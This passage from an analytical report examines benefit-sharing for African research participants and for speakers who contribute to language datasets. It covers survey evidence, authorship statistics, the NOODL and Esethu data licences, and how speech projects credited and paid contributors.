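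The researchers' main fear was "scooping", in which a better-equipped team uses a shared dataset to publish first. One complained that some funders allow only a year before the data must become public, which may be enough for one or two papers. Another suggested keeping data private for two or three years. The fear of scooping resembles Tarkowski's argument that open licences favour whoever can move fastest, but it concerns careers rather than markets. One interviewee called data "a scientific currency" because researchers turn it into publications, which bring promotion.

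Some interviewees also worried about participants. One pointed out that people may supply data for a vaccine they can never get. Another, a scientist who had won a cash award for a publication, chose to give half of it to the San Council, which represents an indigenous people of southern Africa, and half to the doctoral student who had done the work.

The papers give different reasons for the sample size. Brown and colleagues write that the team stopped interviewing once the answers became repetitive, whereas Chabilall and colleagues write that only 16 researchers were available and that the response to their invitations was poor. The team found its interviewees partly through its professional networks and referrals from earlier interviewees. The papers are therefore useful for identifying reasons for reluctance, but not for reliably estimating how common each reason is.

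Between August and December 2020, Shreedhar, Jaenisch and colleagues surveyed teams that follow groups of patients with sudden fevers caused by infections such as dengue and Zika (*Identifying the motivators, benefits and barriers to sharing participant-level data and samples*, 2026). They emailed 285 lead investigators, who could pass the survey on to their staff, and received 78 responses. Respondents chose the most important benefits of sharing from lists that differed slightly for data and samples.

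| Benefit of sharing | Patients' data (55 answered) | Samples (46 answered) |
|---|---|---|
| More chances of authorship | 62% | Not listed |
| More funding or grants | 53% | 52% |
| Long-term capacity building, such as a funded research post | 44% | 46% |
| Short-term capacity building, such as a course | 35% | 39% |
| Free or cheaper access to new tests, treatments or prevention | 25% | 44% |
| An access fee | Not listed | 7% |

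Only three of the 46 people who answered about samples chose an access fee. The researchers wanted money for more research rather than payment for what they had already collected. The share who chose authorship depends heavily on the question. Only 16 percent chose it when Shreedhar and colleagues asked for the three strongest motives for sharing data.

Of the eighteen respondents who described their worst experience of sharing, four had never heard what the recipients found, and four had received no credit or other benefit. Patients make much the same complaint about researchers. But only six of the 78 respondents worked with African patient groups, so the survey provides little evidence about Africa in particular.

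African researchers can also be reluctant to share data. Bangani and Moyo (2019), in *Data Sharing Practices among Researchers at South African Universities*, found that most preferred using other people's data to sharing their own. Abebe and colleagues report that only 19.4 percent said they currently shared their data, and list fear of misuse and lack of resources among the reasons. This figure doesn't show what researchers would accept in return for sharing more, or whether they gave anything back to participants.

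### Who gets the credit

Authorship is easier to measure than most other returns. *Who is telling the story* (Mbaye, Gebeyehu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 1,182 papers from research done in Africa on HIV, malaria, tuberculosis, salmonella infections, Ebola and Buruli ulcer. The papers on the first three diseases dated from 2013 to 2016, and the others went back as far as 1980. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the daily work, and the last author is usually the senior scientist who led the project.

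Of these papers, 1,109 had at least one author at an African institution. The first author was at an African institution in 552 papers, and the last author was at one in 458. Mbaye and colleagues give these as 49.8 and 41.3 percent, counting only the 1,109 papers. Out of all 1,182, they are 47 and 39 percent. The figures also vary greatly by disease. The first author was at an African institution in 71 percent of the papers on salmonella but only 29 percent of those on Ebola.

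*Building local capacity for genomics research in Africa*, a separate review of 508 genomics papers published between 2004 and 2013, found that a similar proportion, about 47 percent, had a first author from an institution in sub-Saharan Africa. Nine percent had no author from such an institution.

Mbaye and colleagues classified authors by institution, not nationality, and counted anyone with both an African and a foreign affiliation as African. A British scientist employed in Kenya would therefore count as African, so the review may overstate how often Africans lead the research. Funding may partly explain who leads the research, since African institutions helped fund only 1 to 13 percent of the papers, depending on the disease. Even equal authorship would benefit the scientists but give nothing to the patients whose blood they tested. The same question of who benefits arises in language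 projects, which have their own authorship rules.

### Participants on other people's profits

*It's my blood* (Moodley, Sibanda and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews from 2011 and 2012 with 200 South African research participants at six sites where they had already joined a study and given samples. Seventy-nine said they would mind if researchers or their organisations made a profit. Of these, 34 wanted a share, including one who explained that "it is my blood", and the other 45 said they would be very unhappy.

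Of everyone surveyed, 17 percent wanted a share of the profits, about 23 percent disliked the profit itself, and another 19.5 percent did not mind profits as long as the research served a good cause. A royalty might satisfy the first group but not necessarily the second, who may object to anyone making money from their samples. Moodley and colleagues also cite a survey of 600 people in Egypt, in which almost a third wanted a share of any commercial profits.

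Consent forms for this kind of research often state that participants will receive no royalties. Moodley and colleagues conclude that participants had not fully understood this, but they could not compare participants' answers with the forms they had signed. Some participants may have understood the clause and still thought it unfair. About a fifth felt they had no choice about giving a sample, so their signatures are weak evidence that they accepted the terms. People at other sites might have been even more critical, because the team could work only where the lead investigator did not object to its questions.

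More recently, Adebamowo, Ikhane and colleagues (2026), in *From Acceptable Profit to Fair Return*, asked in more detail what benefits a community in Ibadan, Nigeria, would expect in return for its samples. Yoruba residents gave the samples in 2001 to the HapMap Project, an international effort to catalogue human genetic variation, and an American repository still distributes living cells grown from them. Scientists can now turn such cells into stem cells, which can become many kinds of tissue and may lead to commercial products. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the researchers spoke to 20 residents in two focus groups, and to six elderly members of the project's community advisory board and five American bioethicists.

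The residents and board members generally accepted that companies should make a profit, because companies have to recover their costs. They objected to the sale of the samples themselves, and to the community getting nothing. The benefit they mentioned most often was cheaper access to any resulting medicine. They also wanted lasting facilities, and one resident cited a hall that the HapMap Project had donated. Only a minority favoured a share of profits. One board member suggested 1.5, 2.5 or 5 percent, which overlaps with the 1 to 3 percent that the HUGO committee proposed in 2000.

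Adebamowo and colleagues recommend giving benefits to the community, partly because the samples are anonymous and can't be traced to donors. However, one resident said that the donors should receive compensation if records existed, and that the community should benefit only if they did not. People may therefore support a shared fund partly because the donors can't be identified.

The residents in the focus groups were also not necessarily donors, since Adebamowo and colleagues recruited them because they lived where the HapMap team had collected its samples. A resident who gave no sample can benefit from a hall or a cheap medicine but not from a payment to donors, so residents as a group have a reason to prefer communal benefits, and donors might have answered differently.

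The participants also disagreed about who should deliver the benefits. Some wanted the health ministry to distribute medicines, and others suggested the World Health Organization or an independent body. One board member said the government should do it but complained of "too many bad people" there. In Kilifi, by contrast, most community participants had treated the government as a safeguard. Adebamowo and colleagues say that their close relationship with the community, including having former HapMap researchers on the team, may have made people too optimistic about what researchers could deliver.

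### Test results or money

Participants in a Botswana study preferred information to money. For *Do solidarity and reciprocity obligations compel African researchers to feedback individual genetic* (2020), Ralefala, Kasule and colleagues held group sessions between February 2019 and March 2020 with 44 adolescents and 49 parents and caregivers from a genetic study of children with HIV and tuberculosis. Participants learned about genes and discussed imaginary cases, such as a researcher who unexpectedly discovers that a woman has a high genetic risk of breast cancer. Seventy-two returned for a second session a week later, and 12 gave individual interviews.

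Almost all of them thought researchers should tell participants their individual genetic results. Some wanted to know how to look after their health. Others argued that the research could not have happened without them, or that their children had put up with painful blood tests. One parent said research should be "tit-for-tat". A parent also warned researchers who did not help participants would find it harder to recruit people for the next study.

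Most participants opposed payment beyond transport and meals. They feared that it would make their participation look bought, or that people would join only for the money. Research ethicists have similar worries about undue inducement. The question was hypothetical, though, because the genetic study had no plan to return individual results. Ralefala and colleagues did not examine whether returning them would be practical, and they acknowledge that people might feel differently when faced with a real result.

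*The Impact of Research Results Feedback on the Lived Experiences* describes older participants in AWI-Gen, an H3Africa project on genes and health, at the DIMAMO research site in South Africa. They appreciated the food and money they received, but some wanted more to help with their social and economic needs. Some had used the payments to support their families, especially when the household received no government grant.

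The two groups were answering different questions, since participants in Botswana discussed what researchers ought to do, while those at DIMAMO talked about money they had received and spent. Age and poverty may also matter, because an adolescent has longer to benefit from a genetic result, and a pensioner feeding a family may need cash this week. The contrast is a good reason not to assume that African participants in general prefer one or the other.

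Support for returning results is fairly consistent elsewhere. In *Perspectives on returning individual and aggregate genomic research results to study participants*, 69 Kenyans, 44 of them community members, agreed that researchers should return results in some form. *The social construction of genomics and genetic analysis in ocular diseases* reports that people in Ibadan who discussed a genetic study of eye disease all wanted their results. They knew the research could help others but expected donors to benefit first. Ewuoso and colleagues also conclude that donors should come first, based on the philosophical idea of partiality.

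Some participants also believed researchers had promised them results. *Informed consent in genomic research and biobanking* describes AWI-Gen participants who learned their height, weight and blood pressure. Some were grateful for being referred to hospital when a reading was abnormal. But field staff had led them to expect feedback from later tests, and one woman said they were "still waiting" for it. Her complaint is easier to judge than a claim to a share of profits, because it depends on what the field staff said rather than how much anyone earned.

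Returning individual results reduces donors' privacy, because a project must keep a link between each sample and its donor. The HapMap samples have no such link, so the Ibadan donors cannot receive a diagnosis or a payment. Researchers who want to offer either must decide to do so before they remove the names.

### Professionals speaking for participants

Professionals sometimes recommend benefits that would go mainly to other professionals. For *Benefit sharing in genomic and biobanking research in Uganda*, Mwaka, Bagenda and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and 19 members of research ethics committees. *The Impact of Research Results Feedback* describes participants who wanted more money for their families, then immediately cites the Uganda study to support training scientists in developing countries and strengthening regulation. Training local scientists may eventually lead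 to better treatments for those families, but that could take many years.

Professionals' support for returning results is also less certain than it first appears. In *Perspectives of researchers, science policy makers and research ethics committee members*, 92 percent of those who answered (24 of 26) agreed that researchers should return individual genetic results, but another 84 people left the question blank.

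It is much harder to find out what people want in return for speech recordings or farm data. *Feedback of individual genetic and genomics research results* involved 42 rural Ugandans, mostly subsistence farmers, but it covered genetic testing, not data about their farms. For speech, much of the available comment comes from meetings about AI, such as the June 2025 panel where Omino and Govender spoke about language communities. Remarks at such meetings are weaker evidence than interviews with contributors, because organisers choose panellists for their expertise and nobody checks whether people who speak the languages agree with them. The remarks cannot show whether someone who recorded Ewe for the Ghanaian dataset would prefer a higher fee, a free voice assistant or a share of a company's income.

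### From a wish to a fair price

Even a large, careful survey of contributors would not determine what they are owed. The people in Ibadan who asked for cheap medicines did not have to give anything up for them, and nobody knows whether the stem cells will lead to a medicine. If given the choice, some might take a small payment now over a discount on a possible future drug. Researchers could test this with real offers, but these would have to be small enough not to pressure people into taking part.

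People's requests also depend on what they have come to expect. Someone who has only ever received bus fare and lunch may be content with that, but this does not entitle a company to keep everything else. Participants may also repeat what researchers have taught them. The parents in Botswana who rejected payment because research is voluntary had already been through a consent process, which normally stresses that point. If a contributor asks for 5 percent of a company's profits, whether that is fair depends on what she gave, what she agreed to and how much the company earned.

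## What the new African data licences require

Speakers and farmers cannot insist on a benefit from their data unless someone makes it a condition of use. Two African licences try to set such a condition. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit before they use a dataset. The Esethu licence charges companies from outside Africa a fee, which must pay for recording more speech. Under both licences, the benefit goes first to an organisation, and speakers depend on that organisation to pass it on.

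### Two earlier licences

Creative Commons has withdrawn its Developing Nations licence, but AboutCode's *Developing Nations 2.0*, an entry in a database of licences, reproduces the text. The licence let anyone in a developing nation, meaning any country that the World Bank did not class as high-income, copy, adapt and distribute a work there free of charge. Nobody could export the work to a high-income country, and anyone who put it online had to take reasonable steps to keep out readers in those countries, for example by asking for a postal address.

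People in rich countries gained no rights from it, so they had no reason to give anything back. The Kaitiakitanga licence, which the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media developed for its language data, is meant to create an exchange. Tarkowski summarises its principles as guardianship of the data and a flow of benefits back to the communities that supplied them. Te Hiku Media argues that simply open-sourcing its data would help others to colonise Māori digitally. NOODL combines elements of both licences. It sorts users by the World Bank's country classes but lets people in rich countries use the data if they offer something in return.

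### NOODL clause by clause

Okorie and Omino developed NOODL in 2024 with other researchers. They launched it that September at a workshop in Dakar, according to *NOODL*, a project page from CIPIT, the research centre that Omino directs. The Igbo name means building up the community.

An article from the same centre, CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, goes through the provisions in order. The first section defines the parties. A dataset provider grants the permissions, and users have different duties depending on whether they belong to a developing country. A developing country is any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, as in the withdrawn Creative Commons licence.

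What it means to belong to a developing country is less clear. CIPIT describes the favoured user as a citizen and resident of such a country, but adds that the term may cover others. Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" developing countries, and Tarkowski describes a test based on the user's location. A Kenyan doctoral student in London would qualify under Okorie and Omino's wording but not under Tarkowski's. None of these versions makes clear how to treat an American company's subsidiary in Nairobi.

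The second section grants users in developing countries permission to use, modify and share the dataset free of charge, and the provider cannot withdraw it from anyone who keeps to the terms. CIPIT describes the grant as both "worldwide" and limited to developing nations. The Developing Nations licence has the same odd pairing, so NOODL's drafters probably borrowed it. The narrower phrase presumably determines where people may use the data.

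Anyone who receives a copy automatically gets the same rights on the same conditions, and users may not add restrictions. The provider does not license its privacy, publicity or moral rights (an author's rights to credit and to object to distortion), but promises not to use them to block a permitted use. That promise can cover only the provider's own rights, so a speaker keeps her rights under data protection law whatever the university has agreed to.

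The third section requires users who share the dataset to keep the credits that the provider supplies, so speakers get credit only if the provider names them or their community. Under the section's share-alike condition, a user in a developing country who shares a modified version must do so under NOODL or a compatible licence.

Users outside developing countries must also pay a royalty or provide some other benefit before they use the data. The provider decides what to ask for. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, help from staff, or an equal part in building the product. Asking in advance means the provider need not trace a company's profits years later. The user owes the benefit even if the product never earns anything, so strictly, NOODL requires reciprocity more than benefit-sharing.

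Under NOODL, the benefit goes to the data provider, although Omino has said that the licence ensures a benefit for the community. Its creators expect a community process, but Tarkowski finds that the licence does not set out how the community should take part in the decision. A university could apparently satisfy the licence by accepting free computing time from a company, even if no speaker gained anything. The split sheet that accompanies the licence can record who contributed, but filling one in is voluntary.

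The remaining sections cover liability and termination. The provider offers the data "as is" and does not guarantee their accuracy. A user who breaks the terms loses permission automatically but regains it by correcting the violation within 30 days. If a developing country becomes high-income, its users have five years to adjust before they can be liable for infringement.

### Selling at home and sending data abroad

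African developers need to know whether they can sell in their own countries what they build with the data, and whether they can pass the data to people in rich countries. Published accounts of NOODL contradict one another on both points, though most come from its creators or their institutions. Omino described a third arrangement in a February 2025 talk, *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*. African developers would receive the data on CC0 terms, developers in countries such as Brazil would get a Creative Commons licence, and large technology companies would have to negotiate.

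| Account | Selling products in developing countries | Passing data to rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Okorie and Omino | Not allowed | Sharing is with people in Africa and developing nations |
| CIPIT, article | Not allowed | Modified data must stay in developing nations, but another passage provides for export after a location check |
| CIPIT, project page | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Tarkowski | No general ban on commercial use | Not discussed |
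| Omino, talk | Allowed for African developers, if CC0 applies | Allowed for African developers, if CC0 applies |

Tarkowski is probably the best guide to whether NOODL restricts sales. He separates how supporters present the licence from its enforceable provisions, and he finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text, which is where a court would normally start. Okorie and Omino's account is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, but an article cannot add a restriction that the licence lacks. The Developing Nations licence, which has a similar definition of a developing country and a similar five-year rule, did not forbid sales either.

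Okorie and Omino explain that developers could not sell products to members of their own community, presumably so that speakers would not have to pay for something they helped to build. This ban would also defeat much of the licence's purpose, because a Nairobi start-up could sell a Dholuo voice assistant in London but not in Kisumu, where far more people speak Dholuo. Okorie and Omino add that users in rich countries have "the same obligation", which could mean the share-alike condition alone or the sales ban as well. If it means only share-alike, an American company that had provided the required benefit could sell in Kisumu when the Nairobi start-up could not.

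The rule on sending data abroad is easier to understand. The Developing Nations licence banned exports to rich countries and used location checks to enforce the ban online, and the check that CIPIT mentions probably has the same purpose. An American company would then have to get the dataset from the provider, which could first state what benefit it wants in return. Without such a rule, a developer in Kenya could give the company a copy.

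The first dataset released under NOODL, a collection of Dholuo speech, adds to the confusion. Its page, Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025), only "encourages" users from developed countries to form partnerships that help the people who contributed. It lists benefits such as translation tools, jobs and scholarships, but requires none of them. NOODL obliges a user to provide the benefit that the provider indicates, so a company could argue that it owes nothing specific. The page also includes a request that nobody re-share the dataset, although NOODL permits re-sharing within developing countries.

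Tarkowski acknowledges that the tiered terms are not fully clear and that more examples would help. Until these are available, a cautious developer should ask the provider to confirm in writing what she may do. This makes a standard licence less convenient, since it is supposed to save people from having to ask.

### The Esethu licence

Some commenters on NOODL wanted it to distinguish Africa from the rest of the world instead of rich countries from poorer ones. Tarkowski reports that this view came particularly from Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, and that it reflected inequalities of power within the Global South. Lelapa then developed its own licence, which *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents together with a dataset of isiXhosa speech.

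Esethu consists of an open licence, Creative Commons' BY-NC-SA, and a commercial one. The open licence lets anyone use the data for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. A company that wants to make money from the data needs the commercial licence, which is free for African entities, while others pay a fee. Nthenya and Lungati, the fictional pair with the crop photographs, overlooked a similar solution, though it did not include the fee exemption for African businesses.

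The licence's effect then depends on who counts as African. If registration in an African country were enough, a large American company could qualify through a subsidiary in Johannesburg. If Africans had to own most of the company, a Nairobi start-up that had raised money from American investors might have to pay. Requiring both would close the loophole for subsidiaries but exclude more local firms. The word "non-commercial" also causes problems, as Okorie and Omino point out in their criticism of existing licences. For example, a company's research laboratory might publish a paper based on the isiXhosa recordings and later use what it learned in a product.

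Rajab and colleagues are more specific than NOODL's creators about how the money must be used. The proceeds must pay for more data in the same language, through a local partner, so that fees fund fairly paid work for speakers. This work consists of making new recordings, and it need not go to the people who made the first ones. An original speaker who is not hired again gets no share of the proceeds from her recordings, although she may benefit from better software in her language.

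Rajab and colleagues also project that reinvesting licence income could expand a dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in twelve months, with 700 speakers and enough work for four full-time transcribers. Their stated assumptions do not support this. Monthly licence income starts at 1 percent of what the original dataset cost to create and grows by 20 percent each quarter. If the cost of recording an hour of speech stays the same, the first month's income pays for a tenth of an hour and the whole year's for about 1.6 hours. Adding 883 hours would take about 88 times the original cost, so the projection would need far cheaper recording or much more money from elsewhere.

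### Three companies and one speech dataset

The table compares how the licences would affect three hypothetical companies that want the same speech dataset in order to sell a voice assistant: a Nairobi start-up, a Chinese company and an American company. Local people own and run each company, and none has subsidiaries abroad. The table assumes that Tarkowski is right about NOODL and commercial use.

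| Licence | Nairobi start-up | Chinese company | American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Free, no conditions | Free, no conditions | Free, no conditions |
| CC BY | Free with credit | Free with credit | Free with credit |
| NOODL | Free, with credit and share-alike | Same terms as the start-up, while China is below the high-income line | Must first provide the benefit that the provider names, then credit and share-alike |
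| Esethu | Free | Pays a fee | Pays a fee |

The World Bank classes Kenya as a lower-middle-income country, according to the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *Low/Lower-Middle Income Economy Countries* (2025), so the Nairobi start-up clearly does not owe the benefit that NOODL requires. China is close to the high-income threshold, but Tarkowski noted in April 2026 that the extra duties did not apply to it. The World Bank revises its classes every July. If it moves China into the high-income group, new Chinese users will owe a benefit and existing users will have the five-year grace period.

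Tarkowski finds this result odd because some of the largest AI companies are Chinese, and one would expect NOODL to treat them like their American rivals. The argument about who reaches the market first applies to both groups, yet NOODL gives a well-equipped company in Beijing the same free access as a start-up in Nairobi.

The Chinese company's duties might amount to less than the table suggests. The credit and share-alike requirements apply only when a user shares the data or a modified version of them. A company that trains a model privately and offers only an online service shares neither. Software developers had the same problem when companies ran open-source programs on their own servers without distributing them. Some developers responded with a stricter licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, which Tarkowski cites as a precedent. NOODL closes this gap for American companies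 by requiring a benefit before any use, but not for Chinese ones.

The American company may also be able to do without the provider. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo speech under CC0, although contributors have validated only 30. A provider can ask for a substantial benefit only if its data are better than the free alternative or contain something the alternative lacks, such as a particular dialect or medical vocabulary.

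### The legal right behind the licence

Okorie and Omino cite *Thomas v Sorrell*, a seventeenth-century English case in which the judge explained that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". A licensor therefore needs some legal right that a user would infringe without the licence. Someone who can already use the data lawfully does not need a licence and has no reason to accept its conditions.

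Copyright does not protect facts. American courts may protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but a plain table of rainfall or maize yields contains little that is original. A company might therefore be able to lawfully copy much of a farm dataset released under NOODL.

Speech has a stronger legal basis for licensing because, as Omino explains, a recording is a copyright work owned by whoever makes it. If the university makes the recording, it has a right to license and the speaker does not. In many projects, however, speakers record themselves on their own phones, so they could arguably be the first owners. A careful provider would settle ownership in the consent form or a contract.

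Okorie and Omino list other foundations for a data licence, including contracts, confidentiality and technical locks on the files. A contract can cover raw facts as well as creative works, because the user's duty comes from her own agreement. But it generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user breaks the contract by posting the files on a public website, the provider must rely on copyright against anyone who downloads them there.

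Licence terms can still change behaviour without a lawsuit. According to Omino, the African language-technology group Masakhane was using JW300, a dataset that contained text in African languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. When the group asked for legal advice on whether this was allowed, Omino's colleagues found that the site's copyright notice excluded text and data mining, and Masakhane stopped using the dataset. A less careful user might not have asked for advice or followed it.

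### Copies, models and undetected breaches

Anyone who receives a copy of a NOODL-licensed dataset receives it on the same terms. It is less clear whether those terms cover a model trained on the dataset. CIPIT describes "adapted material" as anything made from the dataset by modifying it in a way that requires the provider's permission. A cleaned or translated version of the dataset would probably qualify. A trained speech model consists of numerical settings and normally does not include the recordings, so whether it qualifies depends on whether the law requires permission for training, which varies between countries.

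If a model counts as adapted material, anyone who shares it must use NOODL or a compatible licence. If not, the share-alike condition covers only the dataset, and a user can sell the model on any terms. The benefit that NOODL requires from users in rich countries avoids part of this problem because it is owed before training begins. But a company that believes it needs no permission to train is unlikely to feel obliged to provide the benefit.

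Somebody also has to notice the breach. Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its licensors may be unable to trace people who ignore the terms, let alone take action against them. It is hard to tell which recordings were used to build a finished voice assistant, particularly if its maker combined several datasets. A Kenyan university that did find evidence might have to sue in an American court and prove its loss. Under the 30-day rule, a company that has already trained a model could perhaps correct its breach by providing the benefit late. If so, it would lose little by waiting until somebody complained.

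Okorie and Omino propose that governments set and enforce a standard for all AI developers who use other people's datasets. This would relieve universities of the cost of suing, though an African regulator may have little power over a company with no office or assets in its country.

Controlled access is a more immediate option. Tarkowski describes tools on Hugging Face that let data holders register requests and monitor use without fully closing a dataset. A provider that approves each download knows who has the data and can make every user sign a contract. It could also withhold the files from an American company until the company delivered the benefit, which would be far easier than pursuing the company afterwards. But someone has to run the system and answer requests, and a small project may not have the staff.

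### Can a tiered licence still be open?

Some advocates of openness resisted NOODL because they feared that the licence would fence off a resource that everybody should share. Okorie and Omino reply that a licence with extra duties for some users can still be open as long as it permits some access and use. Omino also rejects the idea that communities oppose sharing. As Tarkowski quotes her, they are saying "that the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

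Okorie and Omino's test seems too generous, because almost any paid licence permits some access and use. NOODL is open in the usual sense to a developer in Accra, but not to one in Boston, who has to ask for the price. A dataset under NOODL is much more accessible than a trade secret but less accessible than one under CC BY. Its creators could agree with this and still argue that the restrictions are worthwhile.

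Charging users according to where they live is not unusual. Publishers have long sold cheaper editions of textbooks in poorer countries. When the moderator at Omino's talk asked whether the law allows a licensor to distinguish between users by geography, Omino replied that she would like to hear why it would not, and the textbook example gives her some support.

Extra licences may make data harder to combine, including for African researchers. Masakhane's MakerereNLP project released speech and text in African languages under a Creative Commons licence with its own share-alike condition. A researcher who merges those data with a NOODL dataset may be unable to publish the result without breaching one of the licences, because each requires its own terms. She would not have this problem with CC0 or CC BY datasets. Okorie and Omino recognise that another licence adds to the confusion and call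 for tools that check licence compatibility.

### Where to draw the line between users

Okorie and Omino base their case for tiered licences on computing power and other resources, but a country's average income is only a rough guide to a particular user's resources. Under NOODL, a two-person start-up in Portugal owes a benefit but Alibaba does not. If the licence's definition were applied literally, developers in Seychelles, an African country that the World Bank classes as high-income, would also owe a benefit. Esethu treats Alibaba and Google alike, but it also charges a start-up in Bolivia while letting a large South African bank use isiXhosa recordings for free.

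In her talk, Omino described the users who must negotiate as multi-million-dollar technology companies, so a test based on revenue or staff numbers would fit the argument better. It would require the large Chinese company to negotiate but exempt the Portuguese start-up. It would be harder to apply than a test based on a country's income class, which anyone can look up in a minute. A provider in Kisumu would need to see a company's accounts, and a large firm could get the data through a small subsidiary.

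Others have suggested different terms for different sectors, such as health and language data. Okorie and Omino agree that this would suit some cases. Patients face greater privacy risks than people who read sentences aloud for language datasets, whatever the income of the country where the user lives. A licence for health data would probably need to address what users do with the data as well as who they are.

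### What funders allow

Many dataset creators cannot choose among these options. According to Omino, many funding agreements for language data require release under CC0. In a February 2026 post, Creative Commons wrote that funders often mandate either CC BY or CC0 for publicly funded research. Masakhane's projects show that CC0 is not universal, but a grant that requires CC BY or CC0 rules out NOODL and Esethu.

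Funders have good reasons for insisting on standard terms, which let researchers combine datasets without hiring a lawyer and give the public access to work it may have paid for. But some grantees may accept these terms without knowing what they give up. In workshops on licensing, Okorie found that many people in African language technology used open licences without fully understanding them. Maseno University, which helped run the Dholuo pilot, adds that communities that have been exploited in the past may see little appeal in giving their data to foreign companies for no economic return.

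Creative Commons now accepts much of this criticism. In a post, it acknowledges that its licences, by design, cannot prevent extractive reuse of open content. It also says that its work with major funders to standardise on CC BY or CC0 assumed that those terms suit all data. It is asking whether to use its influence to support community licences where its own fall short, but has deliberately not reached a conclusion. The post grew out of discussions with Okorie and Omino, among others, so it shows that they have persuaded an influential organisation to listen, but it is not an independent assessment of NOODL.

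Some funders have already made exceptions. The Mozilla Foundation and GIZ, the German development agency, supported the Dholuo dataset that uses NOODL. Mozilla and Meta each paid for part of Okorie and Omino's work on the licence. Meta would have to provide a benefit if it used a NOODL dataset. Other projects remain bound by their grant agreements.

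## Language-data projects: who was credited and who was paid

Several African speech projects have now adopted the new licences or kept ordinary open ones, so there is some evidence of what their contributors received. Some paid speakers for their recording time, and one has published its rates. But as of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any speaker receiving money from a later sale of the data. Crediting contributors is cheaper than paying them, and one African research group is unusually generous with credit.

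### Authorship for data and lived experience

Masakhane, the language-technology group behind MasakhaNER, invites people to be authors of a paper if they contributed results, data, code or "lived experiences". Okorie reports this rule in *Participatory research and joint authorship/production of African datasets*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat. One kind of contribution is enough, so a Setswana speaker who supplied sentences, or explained why a translation sounds rude, could be an author alongside the engineer who trained the model. By contrast, patients who give blood for a medical study rarely become authors of the paper.

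Larger speech projects have not gone this far. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) has 17 authors and describes a Kenyan dataset that 4,677 people recorded. Size does not fully explain this, because the isiXhosa dataset ViXSD, which Lelapa AI released under its Esethu licence, had only eight speakers. Rajab and colleagues, 15 authors in all, thank the speakers as a group without naming them. Naming eight people would have been easy, although some may have preferred to stay anonymous.

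One compromise is to credit contributors under a group name. The paper on NaijaVoices, a Nigerian speech dataset, lists the "NaijaVoices Community" as an author. This credits the speakers without identifying any of them, but a graduate looking for work cannot easily put it on a CV. Authorship is also more useful to some contributors than others, since a publication can help a linguist get promoted but probably does little for a farmer.

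### Splitting a ten-hour dataset

Okorie's 2024 post presents the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, a data version of the split sheet that people often sign when they write a song together. The songwriters' form lists each person's name, role and percentage, and the percentages must add up to 100. Songwriters receive the form before they start, agree on the percentages as soon as the song is finished and keep signed copies.

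A split sheet is neither a copyright agreement nor a licence, so a 5 percent share pays nothing unless the dataset earns money and its owner has promised in another document to divide the income according to the sheet.

Suppose 25 people make a ten-hour dataset of sentences about health. Twenty speakers each spend two hours reading aloud. A nurse writes the sentences, two people check the recordings, an engineer builds the app, and a coordinator finds the speakers. The table shows three ways to divide the credit. The last assumes that an hour of the engineer's work costs $25, an hour of the nurse's costs $10, and an hour of anyone else's costs $5.

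| Role | People | Total hours | Equal share per person | By hours worked | By cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 20 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Nurse | 1 | 40 | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Checkers | 2 | 60 | 8% | 30% | 15% |
| Engineer | 1 | 40 | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| Coordinator | 1 | 20 | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Total | 25 | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a company later paid $1,000 for the dataset, each speaker would get $40 under equal shares, $10 if the money were divided by hours worked, or $5 if it were divided by labour costs. The engineer would get $40, $200 or $500. Equal shares do not account for the nurse having worked twenty times as long as any one speaker. Counting hours leaves out skill, and counting costs reproduces the labour market's pay gaps. None of the methods measures what the buyer wants, which may be mainly the voices if the company has its own engineers.

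Lived experience is even harder to price. An elder might explain in one afternoon which words for an illness people avoid in public, but the nurse's sentences might be useless without that advice. IPKat's post suggests that each community of dataset makers could settle on customary splits, as musicians do in some genres. Small projects would then not have to argue over the split, though speakers who joined after the custom was set would have little say in it.

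Okorie writes that without a split sheet, the contributors to a song would probably share its royalties equally, or one person might end up with everything. Speakers in the example would do best under equal shares, but may have no legal claim to them. South African law recognises joint authorship only if the authors' contributions cannot be separated, and a speech dataset consists of separate recordings. Someone who reads out another person's sentence may not count as an author.

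### Names that a project should not publish

A split sheet normally includes each contributor's legal name, contact details and signature, which speech projects try to withhold from people who download their data. Mozilla Data Collective hosts DhoNam, the Dholuo dataset released under NOODL, and forbids users from trying to identify the speakers. But the dataset's page lists "contributor's full names" as a field in the project's records. Maseno University, which made the dataset, presumably does not release that field.

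A project could keep the signed sheet private and publish a copy with code numbers, adding names only for speakers who ask to be named. Somebody would then have to store the private sheet safely for as long as the data might earn money, and keep the phone numbers up to date.

Projects that pay speakers already collect most of what they would need to pay them again. Many Kenyans who recorded for AfriVoices-KE, however, were uncomfortable giving their ID and phone numbers. Wanzare and colleagues used these details only for payment, but do not report how long they will keep them. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a South African project that checked contributors' faces as well as their IDs to prevent fraud.

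### What six projects paid

AfriVoices-KE (Kenya) and Swivuriso (South Africa) belong to African Next Voices, a project to record African languages that also has teams in Nigeria and Mali. The Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan work, and it funded the South African work jointly with Meta. The table compares these two datasets with four others.

| Dataset | Hours of speech | Speakers | Pay for recording | Terms for a foreign company | Known buyers or later payments |
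|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DhoNam (Dholuo) | 51 | 59 | No figure available | Must provide a benefit first if from a rich country | None |
| ViXSD (isiXhosa) | 10 | 8 | A "fair rate", no figure | Pays a fee | None |
| NaijaVoices (Igbo, Hausa, Yoruba) | More than 1,800 | More than 5,000 | No figure available | Negotiates an agreement | None |
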